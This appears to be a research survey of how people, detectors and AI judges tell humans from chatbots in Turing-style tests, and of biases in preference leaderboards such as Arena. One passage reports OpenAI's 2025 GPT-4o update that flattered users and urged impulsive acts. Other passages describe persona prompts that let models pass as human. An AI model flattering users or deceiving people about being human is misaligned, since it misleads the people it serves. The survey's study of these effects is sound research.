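Zhao and colleagues measured this mismatch by fitting a second model to the judges' choices, to show how much each feature influenced them, and comparing its weights with the classifier's. The *alignment* is 1 if the judges used the features exactly as the classifier did, and −1 if they drew the opposite conclusion from each one. For human judges, it was 0.78 and 0.70 in the two tasks with GPT-4, and 0.62 and 0.35 with GPT-5. When GPT-5 was the judge, it was 0.92 in both tasks.

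People who often used chatbots were better at finding GPT-5's answers and gave punctuation and typing errors more appropriate weight. This supports the idea that the others relied on outdated assumptions about how machines write. However, frequent users were no better at finding the human answer, and chatbot use made no difference to accuracy in the GPT-4 experiment.

The judges also explained their choices in writing, so the researchers could check whether the features they mentioned predicted their verdicts. Alignment between explanations and choices was about 0.63 for people in the GPT-4 experiment but 0.30 for GPT-5, whose verdicts were far more accurate than any person's. GPT-5 described an analytical tone, easy reading and a lot of detail as signs of AI, but it tended to judge answers with these features to be human. A person who learned from GPT-5's explanations would therefore get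 some rules backwards.

The classifier had a large advantage over the people because it had learned from labelled answers. Each person saw one pair and never found out which answer was which. The 93% shows how much evidence the answers contained, but an untrained reader is unlikely to find all of it.

Studies of other kinds of writing also suggest that people miss real differences. In *A moral Turing test*, published by Google DeepMind, people read justifications for moral and other choices and judged whether a person or a language model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time, and their verdicts depended partly on length, typing errors and the use of words such as "I". *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four programs that detect AI writing. The best, Pangram, almost never labelled human writing as AI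 or AI writing as human. It remained accurate on most passages of under 50 words and on texts that other software had rewritten to sound more human.

### Reading a conversation instead of holding one

Chat messages are shorter and more casual than essays, and the judge in a Turing test can ask questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* examines how well people judge conversations without that advantage. The researchers took 500 conversations from the 2023 public test, half with human witnesses and half with machines. Each of 109 undergraduates, the *transcript judges*, read 50 of them and said whether each witness was a human or an AI.

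People who read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the judges who held the conversations. The readers called real people human 58% of the time and the most successful version of GPT-4 human 78% of the time. They still recognised ELIZA in 85% of its transcripts, so they were paying attention, and their difficulty was with the language models.

Asking questions may help less than the gap of 16 points suggests, because the original judges were volunteers from social media and the readers were students. *Judging the Judges* offers a fairer comparison, since its readers and original judges were all students at the same university. There the original judges were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%. Judges are probably less accurate when they read a conversation than when they take part in it, but the difference could be only a few points.

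A live judge also sees how long each reply takes, which a transcript does not show. The readers agreed with the original judges only 55% of the time, close to what unrelated verdicts would produce. Many of the live judges' correct verdicts may therefore have depended on something the readers could not see or did not notice.

Readers judged longer transcripts less accurately, even though these contained more evidence. The researchers think the short transcripts may include more of the easy cases, because the original judges could stop once a witness had revealed what it was.

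*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* reports a much larger gap between readers and live judges. In its main experiment, people who read conversations correctly judged whether a speaker was human 57% of the time on average. In a live version with two witnesses, judges identified GPT-3.5 Turbo every time. But the live judges asked personal questions, and the model sometimes admitted to being an AI. Nobody in the conversations that people read had been trying to expose a machine. When the researchers switched to LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, the live judges also made mistakes.

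### Do chat transcripts contain a usable difference?

Hager and colleagues used transcripts from Jones and Bergen's three-party study, so their results help show whether the human and AI messages in that study differed in ways the judges could have used to tell them apart.

The original judges had picked the person 55% of the time in the pairs of conversations tested. GPTZero, the commercial detector, did so 89% of the time when it saw only the witnesses' messages. The persona made little difference to GPTZero's results, so GPT-4.5 and LLaMa cannot have written like people in every respect, even when they used the persona.

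Even an attentive judge might not have found the difference, because GPTZero relies on word probabilities, which nobody can calculate while chatting. Any reader can see a typing error or an extra comma, but may not notice that the choice of words is slightly too predictable. There may therefore be a case between the two kinds of failure that Zhao and colleagues describe, in which the evidence exists but no person can use it unaided.

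Hager and colleagues trained two classifiers on the transcripts to tell people from machines. One that only counted the witnesses' words was right 47% of the time, so vocabulary alone did not separate the two. DistilBERT, a small language model that takes account of how words fit together, was right 78% of the time. Its input also included the judges' messages, which may have helped it, because judges write differently once they become suspicious.

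Older detection methods were less accurate. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* tested a method that changes a few words in each message and measures how much this lowers the probability a small language model assigns to it. The method was 69% accurate, compared with 64.8% for the live judges, but this figure is a little optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 500 transcripts they tested it on. A simpler method, based only on how probable the witness's words were, was 62% accurate overall and no better than chance on the best version of GPT-4.

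### AI models as judges

General-purpose language models have also served as judges, without any training for the task. Their results range from much worse than people's to much better.

| What the AI judged | AI judge | Its accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation from the 2023 test | GPT-4 | 36% | 49% reading, 65% live |
| One sentence from a conversation | Trained classifier | 66% | 57%, reading the whole conversation |
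| Two conversations from the three-party study | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 55% live |
| Two written answers | GPT-5 | about 90% | 55–65% |
| Members of a group chat | Small open models | 47% | 72% |

The age and size of the model explain part of the range in accuracy. On the three-party transcripts, GPT-3.5 was right 40% of the time, GPT-4 48%, GPT-5.1 up to 68% and GPT-5.5 up to 76%. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed close to chance. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with the most reasoning (58%) than with none (63%).

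The newer judges may also have had a temporary advantage. Hager and colleagues point out that the best of them were released after the models they were judging, and may have been trained on text by those models. An AI judge that can identify text by GPT-4.5 might not be able to identify text by a model released after the judge itself.

GPT-4's accuracy on the 2023 conversations was 36%, well below chance, so it evidently detected a difference but misclassified the texts on the basis of it, as it did when it labelled the longer of two answers as human. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* suggests that a model trained to reproduce human writing may not represent precisely enough how its own writing differs from human writing.

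Another reason for the mixed results is the form of the question. A leaning towards "human" lowers an AI judge's accuracy when it judges one witness at a time, but not when it has to choose between two. GPTZero labelled 77% of the individual three-party conversations correctly. Signal detection theory predicts that a judge of this quality would be right about 86% of the time with pairs, close to the 89% GPTZero achieved.

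The news report *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a study in which seven chatbots acted as judges and identified just three AI participants in 98 tests. That count alone does not show whether the chatbots could tell AI participants from humans, because the same leaning may have led them to call nearly everyone human.

The persona misled GPTZero less than it misled Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. But GPTZero chose correctly in only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, because it detects the statistical traces of language models and ELIZA is not one. Claude and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time. A fraudster using a program that isn't a language model might therefore get past GPTZero but not Claude.

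### Classifiers that learned from examples

The classifier in the second row of the table had a different advantage. It comes from *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), the published version of *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*. The study collected 72,191 verdicts from 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The judges assessed conversations, picture captions, word associations and several visual tasks.

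Most of the AI judges were simple. A language model converted each text into a list of numbers, and a standard classifier learned from labelled examples which lists came from people. Given single sentences from conversations, the classifier correctly identified 65% of those written by humans and 67% of those written by machines. People who read whole conversations correctly identified 66% of the humans but only 47% of the machines. For captions, the classifier correctly identified 72% of the human ones and 83% of the machine ones, compared with 67% and 46% for people.

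Blenderbot, an older chatbot made by Meta, was the hardest machine for people to detect but the easiest for the classifier. When Blenderbot talked to another AI, people judged it human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they judged people talking to each other to be human.

The classifier lost much of its advantage when it had not been trained on the machine it was judging. When the researchers trained it on some chatbots and tested it on others, it did slightly worse with single sentences than people did with conversations. ChatGPT, not trained for the task, was a poor judge when it saw only the conversation it was judging. With one labelled example, it recognised 59% of the humans and 56% of the machines, about the same as people on average.

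### A group chat with hidden machines

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, TuringHotel, in which 17 people and 19 AI agents judged one another under the same conditions. The software put them in chat rooms of four and did not show how many in each room were human. After three minutes, each person and agent had to name the humans among the others.

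People were right 72% of the time and the AI agents 47%. Di Maio and colleagues compare the 72% with a chance level of 12.5%, because they count an answer as correct only if it identifies every human in the room and nobody else. Judging by their other figures, however, the 72% seems to be the share of correct verdicts on individual participants. People identified 66% of the humans they met, but half of those they named as human were machines. If all these figures are for individual verdicts, about 28% of the participants they judged were human, and someone who named nobody as human would also have been right 72% of the time.

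The people's verdicts would still have some value. On the same assumption, they judged 66% of the humans and about 25% of the machines to be human, which gives a d' of about 1.1. This is similar to how well the 2024 judges told ELIZA from humans, and the cues were about as obvious. People wrote an average of 5.3 words per message, and the AI agents wrote more than three times as many. The agents also sent about 3.5 times as many messages and made half as many spelling mistakes.

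The AI agents had access to the same cues but judged too many participants to be human. They ran on small models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, and had no training for the task, so their failure is weak evidence of how larger models such as GPT-5.5 would do.

### Listening instead of reading

*Human or Machine?* tested spoken conversation, which gives judges vocal cues that typed text lacks. The researchers recorded 28 people talking to nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the recordings with dialogues between people. Most of the dialogues with machines lasted 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 players listened to recordings and judged whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine, giving 2,968 verdicts.

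Players judged the speech systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, so no system reached 50%. They recognised real people as human in 87% of the English dialogues and 70% of the Chinese ones.

Raters who scored the recordings in detail found that the systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people did. The main problems were in delivery, such as mechanical rhythm, misplaced emphasis and a lack of hesitations and breaths. The researchers also made dialogues in which synthetic voices read prepared scripts, some close to real conversations. Players judged these dialogues human more often than those of most speech systems but less often than those of real people, so voice quality explains only part of the failure.

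The players could not question the systems, yet they did better than most live judges of typed conversations. A cue that any listener can hear seems to have helped more than the freedom to ask anything. Off-the-shelf AI models judged the same recordings unreliably. The researchers got much better results from a model they had trained to score 18 features of human speech before classifying a recording.

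### Shared knowledge

Judges also differ from one another. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party games, LLaMa with the persona won 45% of its games against undergraduates and 65% against participants from Prolific. That gap is very unlikely to be chance, but the gap for GPT-4.5 with the persona was smaller and could easily be. Shared campus knowledge may explain the students' advantage, as Jones and Bergen suggest, since Prolific participants may live anywhere and have little in common.

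But the witnesses differed too, because each group of judges met human witnesses only from its own group, either students or Prolific participants. The student witnesses may have been more convincing as people. The student judges may also have been better placed to notice a bad imitation of a young person who uses slang. Having each group judge the other's witnesses could separate these explanations. If the student judges kept their advantage with Prolific witnesses, shared knowledge could not explain it.

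The transcript studies offer an indirect comparison of this kind. Student readers called real people human 58% of the time when the witnesses were strangers from the public test, and 73% when they were fellow students. This fits the shared-knowledge explanation, but the readers also called the most convincing machine human more often in the student games (84%, up from 78%). Some of the rise may therefore come from a greater tendency to answer "human" for any witness.

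### Knowledge of AI

One might expect people who know more about AI to be better judges. The evidence is mixed.

| Test | Were people with more knowledge or experience of AI better judges? |
|---|---|
| Public test, 2023 | Yes, those with some knowledge did better than those with none |
| Two-party study, 2024 | No detectable effect |
| Transcripts, 2024 | No detectable effect |
| Three-party study, first released in 2025 | No consistent effect |
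| Paired answers, 2026 | Yes with GPT-5, but only when they looked for the AI answer |
| Speech, 2026 | Yes, accuracy rose from 64% to 79% |

The clearest effect is in the speech test, where the players least familiar with AI were right 64% of the time and the most familiar 79%. However, the players chose to take part and rated their own familiarity, and younger players also did better. People who know a lot about AI may be younger or keener to win, so the 15-point gap is not necessarily due to their knowledge.

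*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* includes a small comparison of 33 AI experts with other people. The experts were better at recognising machines but not clearly better at recognising people. Similarly, frequent chatbot users in the paired-answer study had an advantage only when they looked for the machine. Experience with AI may teach people how machines write but not much about how varied human writing is.

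The results may conflict because experience helps only when the machine still shows its usual habits. Regular users will know the rhythm of speech systems or the punctuation of GPT-5. In the typed tests of 2024 and 2025, most of the convincing machines had a persona prompt that suppressed such habits, so knowing how AI assistants normally write could not help much. No one has tested this explanation directly, and it does not fit the positive result of 2023 well, since the machines in that test had persona prompts too.

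*Human or Machine?* predicts that tests will become harder for machines to pass as the public becomes more familiar with AI. The paired-answer results make this less certain, because machines change too, and many people still used a rule about length that no longer worked.

### Practice and training

The transcript judges of 2024 became slightly more accurate as they worked through their 50 conversations, although nobody told them which verdicts were right. The improvement was only just statistically significant. Many said they first looked at grammar and formality, and later came to distrust forced slang and excessive informality. They met some of the same machine witnesses repeatedly, so they may have noticed a recurring style. Their estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to their actual scores.

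GPT-4 improved in a similar way. It judged 58% of 50 transcripts correctly when it could see the earlier ones and its own verdicts on them, and 36% when it saw each transcript alone. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* concludes that GPT-4 matched the human readers in the first case, but the 58.2% it uses for comparison is the share of real people whom the readers called human. The readers' accuracy was 48.6%, so GPT-4 may have been more accurate than they were when it could see the earlier transcripts.

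*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* tested whether training with feedback helps human judges. During training, the judges learned after each verdict whether it was correct. They were then tested without feedback. Their scores rose slightly in the language tasks, but none of the improvements was statistically significant.

The training may have had so little effect because it was short. When the researchers limited their classifiers to the same small number of examples, the classifiers lost much of their advantage. People then did better with captions, classifiers did better with word associations, and the two were about equal with conversations. Human judges might need far more examples before training made a clear difference.

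More examples would not help a judge if they came from a different model from the one being tested. A judge trained on GPT-4's answers to the short stories would have learned that the longer answer usually comes from the AI, but that rule would have been almost useless with GPT-5.

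## Do ratings and preference votes have the same weaknesses?

Length misled many of the people who looked for GPT-5's answers to the short stories. It also influences people who rate AI answers for quality.

### Scores, side-by-side choices and public votes

One method is to score a single conversation or reply. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated how closely each machine reply matched a reference reply, from 1 to 5 for meaning and from 1 to 3 for style. They also judged whether the reply was reasonable at that point in the conversation. Such scores have the same problem as verdicts in a two-party test, since a strict rater and a lenient one can give the same reply different marks.

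A choice between two answers largely avoids this, as the three-party test does. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK chat with two anonymous models, sending each message to both at once. After at least three turns, participants said which model was better overall and on four narrower points, such as communication style and trust, or called it a tie.

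The best-known votes come from Arena, a public website that began at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks one or declares a tie. Arena also sells an evaluation service, which had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

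### From votes to a ranking

A plain win rate would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each competitor a rating and predicts every result from the gap between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

The 400 comes from the Elo system for rating chess players, and means that a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

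Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 votes out of 100, and B to C in 60 out of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so each rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If C has a rating of 1000, B gets 1070 and A gets 1141. Voters have never compared A with C, but the model multiplies the odds to get 2.25 to 1 and predicts that A would win 69% of the votes. If voters do compare them and A wins only half, no three ratings can fit all the results exactly, so the software chooses the ratings that make the whole set of votes most probable.

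The formula works in nearly the same way as the one that predicts judge accuracy in a three-party test from d'. A gap of 70 points corresponds to a d' of about 0.36, close to the figure for GPT-4 and real people in 2024.

The gaps at the top of Arena's board are much smaller. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings, lists the top two models in early September 2026 as Claude Fable 5 with 1507 points and Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505.

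| Gap in points | Example from September 2026 | Chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | First and second place | 50.3% |
| 18 | First and 12th place | 52.6% |
| 27 | First and 22nd place | 53.9% |
| 100 | – | 64% |
| 400 | – | 91% |

An experimenter would need more than 200,000 votes between the top two models to have a good chance of confirming a preference as slight as 50.3%. The leader had about 27,000 votes against all opponents combined, so small biases can decide how the models rank.

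### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, tried to separate style from substance. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) describes how the group expanded the Bradley-Terry calculation to include differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each feature has its own coefficient, so a model no longer gets credit for votes that its long answers would explain.

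Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for the others. If length is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes between equally good models. That advantage equals about 43 rating points, more than the gap between first and 22nd place in September 2026. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

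Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports a similar effect on a rival leaderboard, which asks people to compare two answers in the middle of an ordinary chat. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Formatting also affected the rankings. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from 9th to 5th place when the calculation adjusted for formatting.

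Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. Some judges in the 2023 public Turing test saw slow replies as a sign that they were talking to a person.

Voters may be right to prefer longer answers. As LMSYS points out, an answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be better, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality. An experiment could measure how much of the preference is bias by randomly varying an answer's length while keeping its content the same. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

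The effect of tone is harder to separate from that of other features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a language model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But in a calculation that also included length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.03, about an eighth of the coefficient for length. Very positive answers may win largely because they are longer, or because better models write them.

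Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. LMArena's example of a very negative answer is a flat statement that nobody has ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, so some of these answers may have won because bluntness was appropriate.

There is less evidence on confident tone. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, which found that assertive wording biases human feedback and that this feedback underweights factual errors. Surge AI, which sells data for training AI and so has a commercial interest in criticising free votes, describes a voter who preferred an answer that said a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge AI thinks the wrong answer won because it looked more confident, but a single vote can't show that, or how often it happens.

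### When users reward agreement

Petrova and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, in which people favored answers that supported their views and were less sensitive to errors than advanced language models were. Relying on this kind of approval caused problems for OpenAI in 2025.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

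OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers gave the model prompts, scored its responses using several reward signals, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

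User approval misled OpenAI again when the company checked the finished model. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users, released the update and later described this as "the wrong call".

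OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its assessment an early one, so its account doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The user trial is clearer evidence, because people liked a version that OpenAI withdrew within days. They may have liked it partly because they were judging too little of the conversation, since a flattering reply can please someone at first but serve them badly over a month. OpenAI wrote in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

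A judge's mistake in a human-or-machine test makes one score wrong, but when a developer trains a model on people's approval, those people's mistakes can change how the model responds to everyone who uses it.

### The dispute over private testing

Companies can also exploit the voting system without changing how anyone votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models. It found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

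Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result, even if the versions are identical, because the highest score is probably due partly to luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them. Arena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, since chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four, but the objection is that a company could publish the luckier score.

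The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent figures from their simulations, about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

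A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such ratings will on average be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. Arena adds that fresh votes after release shrink this excess towards zero. Until then, the excess can affect a model's rank, because only about 15 points separated the top ten models in September 2026.

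The gain can be larger if the versions really differ. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. But a company that tests 27 versions may find either the most capable one or the one whose length and tone please voters most, so the benefit depends on why voters preferred that version.

Singh and colleagues also argue that companies have unequal access to Arena's data and that this access helps them fit their models to the leaderboard. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. Arena says the paper undercounts open models, whose share it puts at 40.9%. But the paper's own figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly differ on this point.

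When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the model trained on Arena data. This objection is fair, although the researchers report that ArenaHard's results correlate very closely with Arena's.

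Arena has changed several of its practices since then. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 Arena has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until the model collects enough votes after its release.

### How far do raters agree?

Arena's votes mostly can't show whether two people would choose the same answer, because each voter normally sees a different pair of answers. Researchers who give several people the same conversation to judge often report *kappa* (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

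In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and said which system the user would find more satisfying, or that the systems were about the same. They agreed on 47% of the pairs (κ = 0.19), and on 65% of those where neither chose a tie.

The votes can still be useful despite this low agreement. If each person picks the more popular dialogue with probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 65% agreement implies that p is about 77%. The majority of five such people would pick the more popular dialogue about 92% of the time. This assumes that all pairs are equally hard to judge and that the raters don't all make the same mistake. If everyone favours the longer answer, adding raters won't correct the bias and will make it look like a consensus.

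Agreement between raters also varies with the method. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, the same three raters agreed less when they chose between two responses (κ between −0.02 and 0.23) than when they made a binary judgement (0.38 to 0.51). In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, raters similarly struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers asked for a yes or no instead.

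But yes-or-no ratings can go wrong too. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), people judged whether users' messages in test conversations sounded natural. Most of the 421 messages passed by majority vote, but raters barely agreed more than chance would predict (κ = 0.06), and the share that individual raters called natural ranged from 12% to 100%. A rater who calls every message natural doesn't help researchers distinguish natural messages from unnatural ones, just as a judge who calls every witness human doesn't help them distinguish people from machines.

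Agreement between raters who score on a scale falls in between. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) reports moderate agreement on conversations with recommendation systems, at 0.44 on a measure similar to κ, compared with 0.33 for the same qualities in an older collection. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), all five raters gave the same overall score to 45% of the dialogues.

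Side-by-side choices can also be much more consistent. *HEART* (2026) collected 42,000 comparisons of emotional-support replies by people and 16 language models, with 15 raters for each pair, and reports a κ of 0.67. The models varied in size and age, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. A forced choice seems to work well when one answer is clearly better and to add noise when both are fine.

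Some disagreement reflects real differences in taste. In Petrova and colleagues' study, the French model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over. The question also affected how often participants declared a tie, from 10% of comparisons when they chose an overall winner to 65% when they were asked about trust, ethics and safety. The conversations had a median of only six turns, and most of them probably gave participants little reason to trust one model more than the other.

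### Which remedies carry over?

Preference votes and human-or-machine verdicts both depend heavily on style, and people usually give them after a short exchange. But they can reward opposite styles. Long, neatly formatted, enthusiastic answers tend to win votes on Arena, while the persona that did best in Turing tests wrote short, casual messages and claimed not to know much. Di Maio and colleagues point out that voters can prefer a model that is obviously not human.

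A preference vote on which chatbot seems more human doesn't test whether either could pass for a person. In *HAL* (2026), 69 people used an Arena-style format to say which of two chatbots felt more human, and a model trained to be more human-like did better. But a chatbot can win such a comparison even if nobody would take either one for a person. To test whether a model can pass for human, researchers need real human witnesses.

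Some remedies help with both kinds of judgement. One is to show each answer or witness equally often on the left and the right. In May 2026 Arena found that some of its voters favoured the model on the left, and it corrected for this in its calculations. Another remedy is to collect fresh data after making a selection. Jones and Bergen tested their chosen persona prompt in new games for the same reason that Arena now waits for new votes after a release.

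Preference votes can also include a manipulation check similar to ELIZA. A researcher can add pairs in which one answer contains a known error, such as the one about the cake pans, and count how often people choose that answer. Unlike the other pairs, these have a known correct choice, so they can expose a bias that all the raters share.

Correcting for length makes more sense on Arena than in a human-or-machine test. On Arena, it removes an influence that may have nothing to do with quality. In a human-or-machine test, long answers are legitimate evidence that the witness is a machine, and a pass rate corrected for length would describe conversations that never took place. Researchers can still use the same calculation to find out which cues judges relied on.

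Arena also discards votes (less than 4% of the total) from conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, because knowing the name could influence the vote. In a Turing test, the judge's whole task is to find out whether the witness is a human or a machine, so the same filter would discard the most relevant conversations.

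## What should a test that relies on human identification control and report?

Unlike most preference votes, a human-or-machine test has a right answer that the experimenter knows. But the result depends on who the judges are, how long they have and what instructions the machine receives, and careful experimenters can disagree about all three.

### One model, two results

Jones and Bergen ran their five-minute test first with students and then with Prolific participants. They counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, as long as ELIZA's was significantly below 50%. Without a persona prompt, each of their two main language models passed with one group of judges and failed with the other.

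| Machine, no persona | Judges | Games won | Win rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Prolific | 33 of 70 | 47% | Pass |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Students | 14 of 53 | 26% | Fail |
| GPT-4.5 | Prolific | 32 of 76 | 42% | Pass |
| GPT-4.5 | Students | 18 of 65 | 28% | Fail |

Prolific participants and students are both defensible choices. Prolific participants are strangers to one another, like most people who meet online, whereas students can question each other about the campus they share. The human witnesses also came from different groups, and the prompts differed slightly. The gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance for LLaMa (p ≈ 0.02), but it could be for GPT-4.5 (p ≈ 0.08).

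The two passes also depended on the number of games. If GPT-4.5 had played 110 games instead of 76 with Prolific judges and kept its 42%, it would have failed with them too. Neither model would have passed an equivalence test with a ten-point margin.

### Choosing and motivating the witnesses

Every test needs human witnesses, because a machine's pass rate means little unless the reader knows how often the same judges accept real people. Jones and Bergen argue that two-party and three-party tests support different conclusions. In their view, a machine that does well in a two-party test is easy to mistake for a person, while one that wins half its three-party games is indistinguishable from a person. The second conclusion applies only to the judges in the test, because the detector GPTZero could usually tell machines from people using the same transcripts.

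Using human witnesses requires money and time. They have to be available when the judge is and understand their role. At Canterbury, Temtsin and colleagues asked participants "What is your role in the game?" before play began, but still discarded eight of their 84 trials because someone had misunderstood.

The human witnesses also need a reason to try to seem human. Someone who is bored, or who pretends to be a bot for fun, makes the machine look better than it is. A bonus for each game in which the judge identifies them as human would help, and a similar bonus for correct verdicts would motivate the judges. Jones and Bergen list incentives among the variations they have not tested. Bonuses add expense, and people who are paid to seem human may overact, so the machine would no longer be compared with people conversing normally.

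Including a weak program such as ELIZA tests whether judges can detect any machine at all. But ELIZA was used in 13% of the games in the five-minute study and 24% in the 15-minute study, and those games could have been used to make the main result more precise. ELIZA is also very easy to spot. GPT-4o without a persona was a more informative check in the five-minute games, because its 22% win rate showed that judges could recognise a modern language model. A good design would include one witness of each kind and randomise the order, since a judge who has just talked to ELIZA may expect too little of the next machine.

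### Choosing the judges and what to tell them

In a two-party test, the experimenter should tell judges what share of the witnesses are machines. Otherwise each judge has to guess the share, and the verdicts partly reflect those guesses. The software should then choose a human or a machine at random for each conversation, at the stated rate. If judges know that exactly four of their eight witnesses are machines, they can work out the last one by counting. A three-party test avoids the need to guess or state a share, because each judge knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine.

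The choice of judges also determines what the machine has to imitate. *Normality and the Turing Test* warns that a careless choice of participants may equate intelligence with the behaviour of one community, most likely a Western, educated and rich one. A representative sample reduces this risk, but it costs more than a class of psychology students, and its judges have less in common with the witnesses.

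A capable machine can fail a test because it lacks knowledge that the judges and human participants share. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* gives the example of a group of agents that all store the same password. A judge from the group can ask for it, and an outsider will fail however capable it is. To fix this, the paper lets the imitator question a member of the group before the test. In a test with students, the equivalent of the password might be the name of a campus café. Jones and Bergen gave their models some facts of this kind. Such help makes the test fairer but also easier, so the experimenter should publish exactly what information the machine received.

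### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

Judges also need enough time and enough replies to follow up a suspicion. Long games are expensive, but some designs are very demanding, such as the test for a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor over whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

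*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out full rules for a test with three judges, three human witnesses ("foils") and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, or eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A session consists of at least three trials. The foils must be strangers to the judges and try to respond in as human a way as possible. All the candidates may invent their life stories.

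The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges call it human.
2. Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The second condition compares the machine with real people, so the machine can't pass just because the judges call everyone human. But even a perfect imitator would often fail this condition. If the judges could not tell the four candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet it only 56% of the time, since it has to rank roughly in the top half. Its chance of meeting both conditions in one trial is therefore at most 56%.

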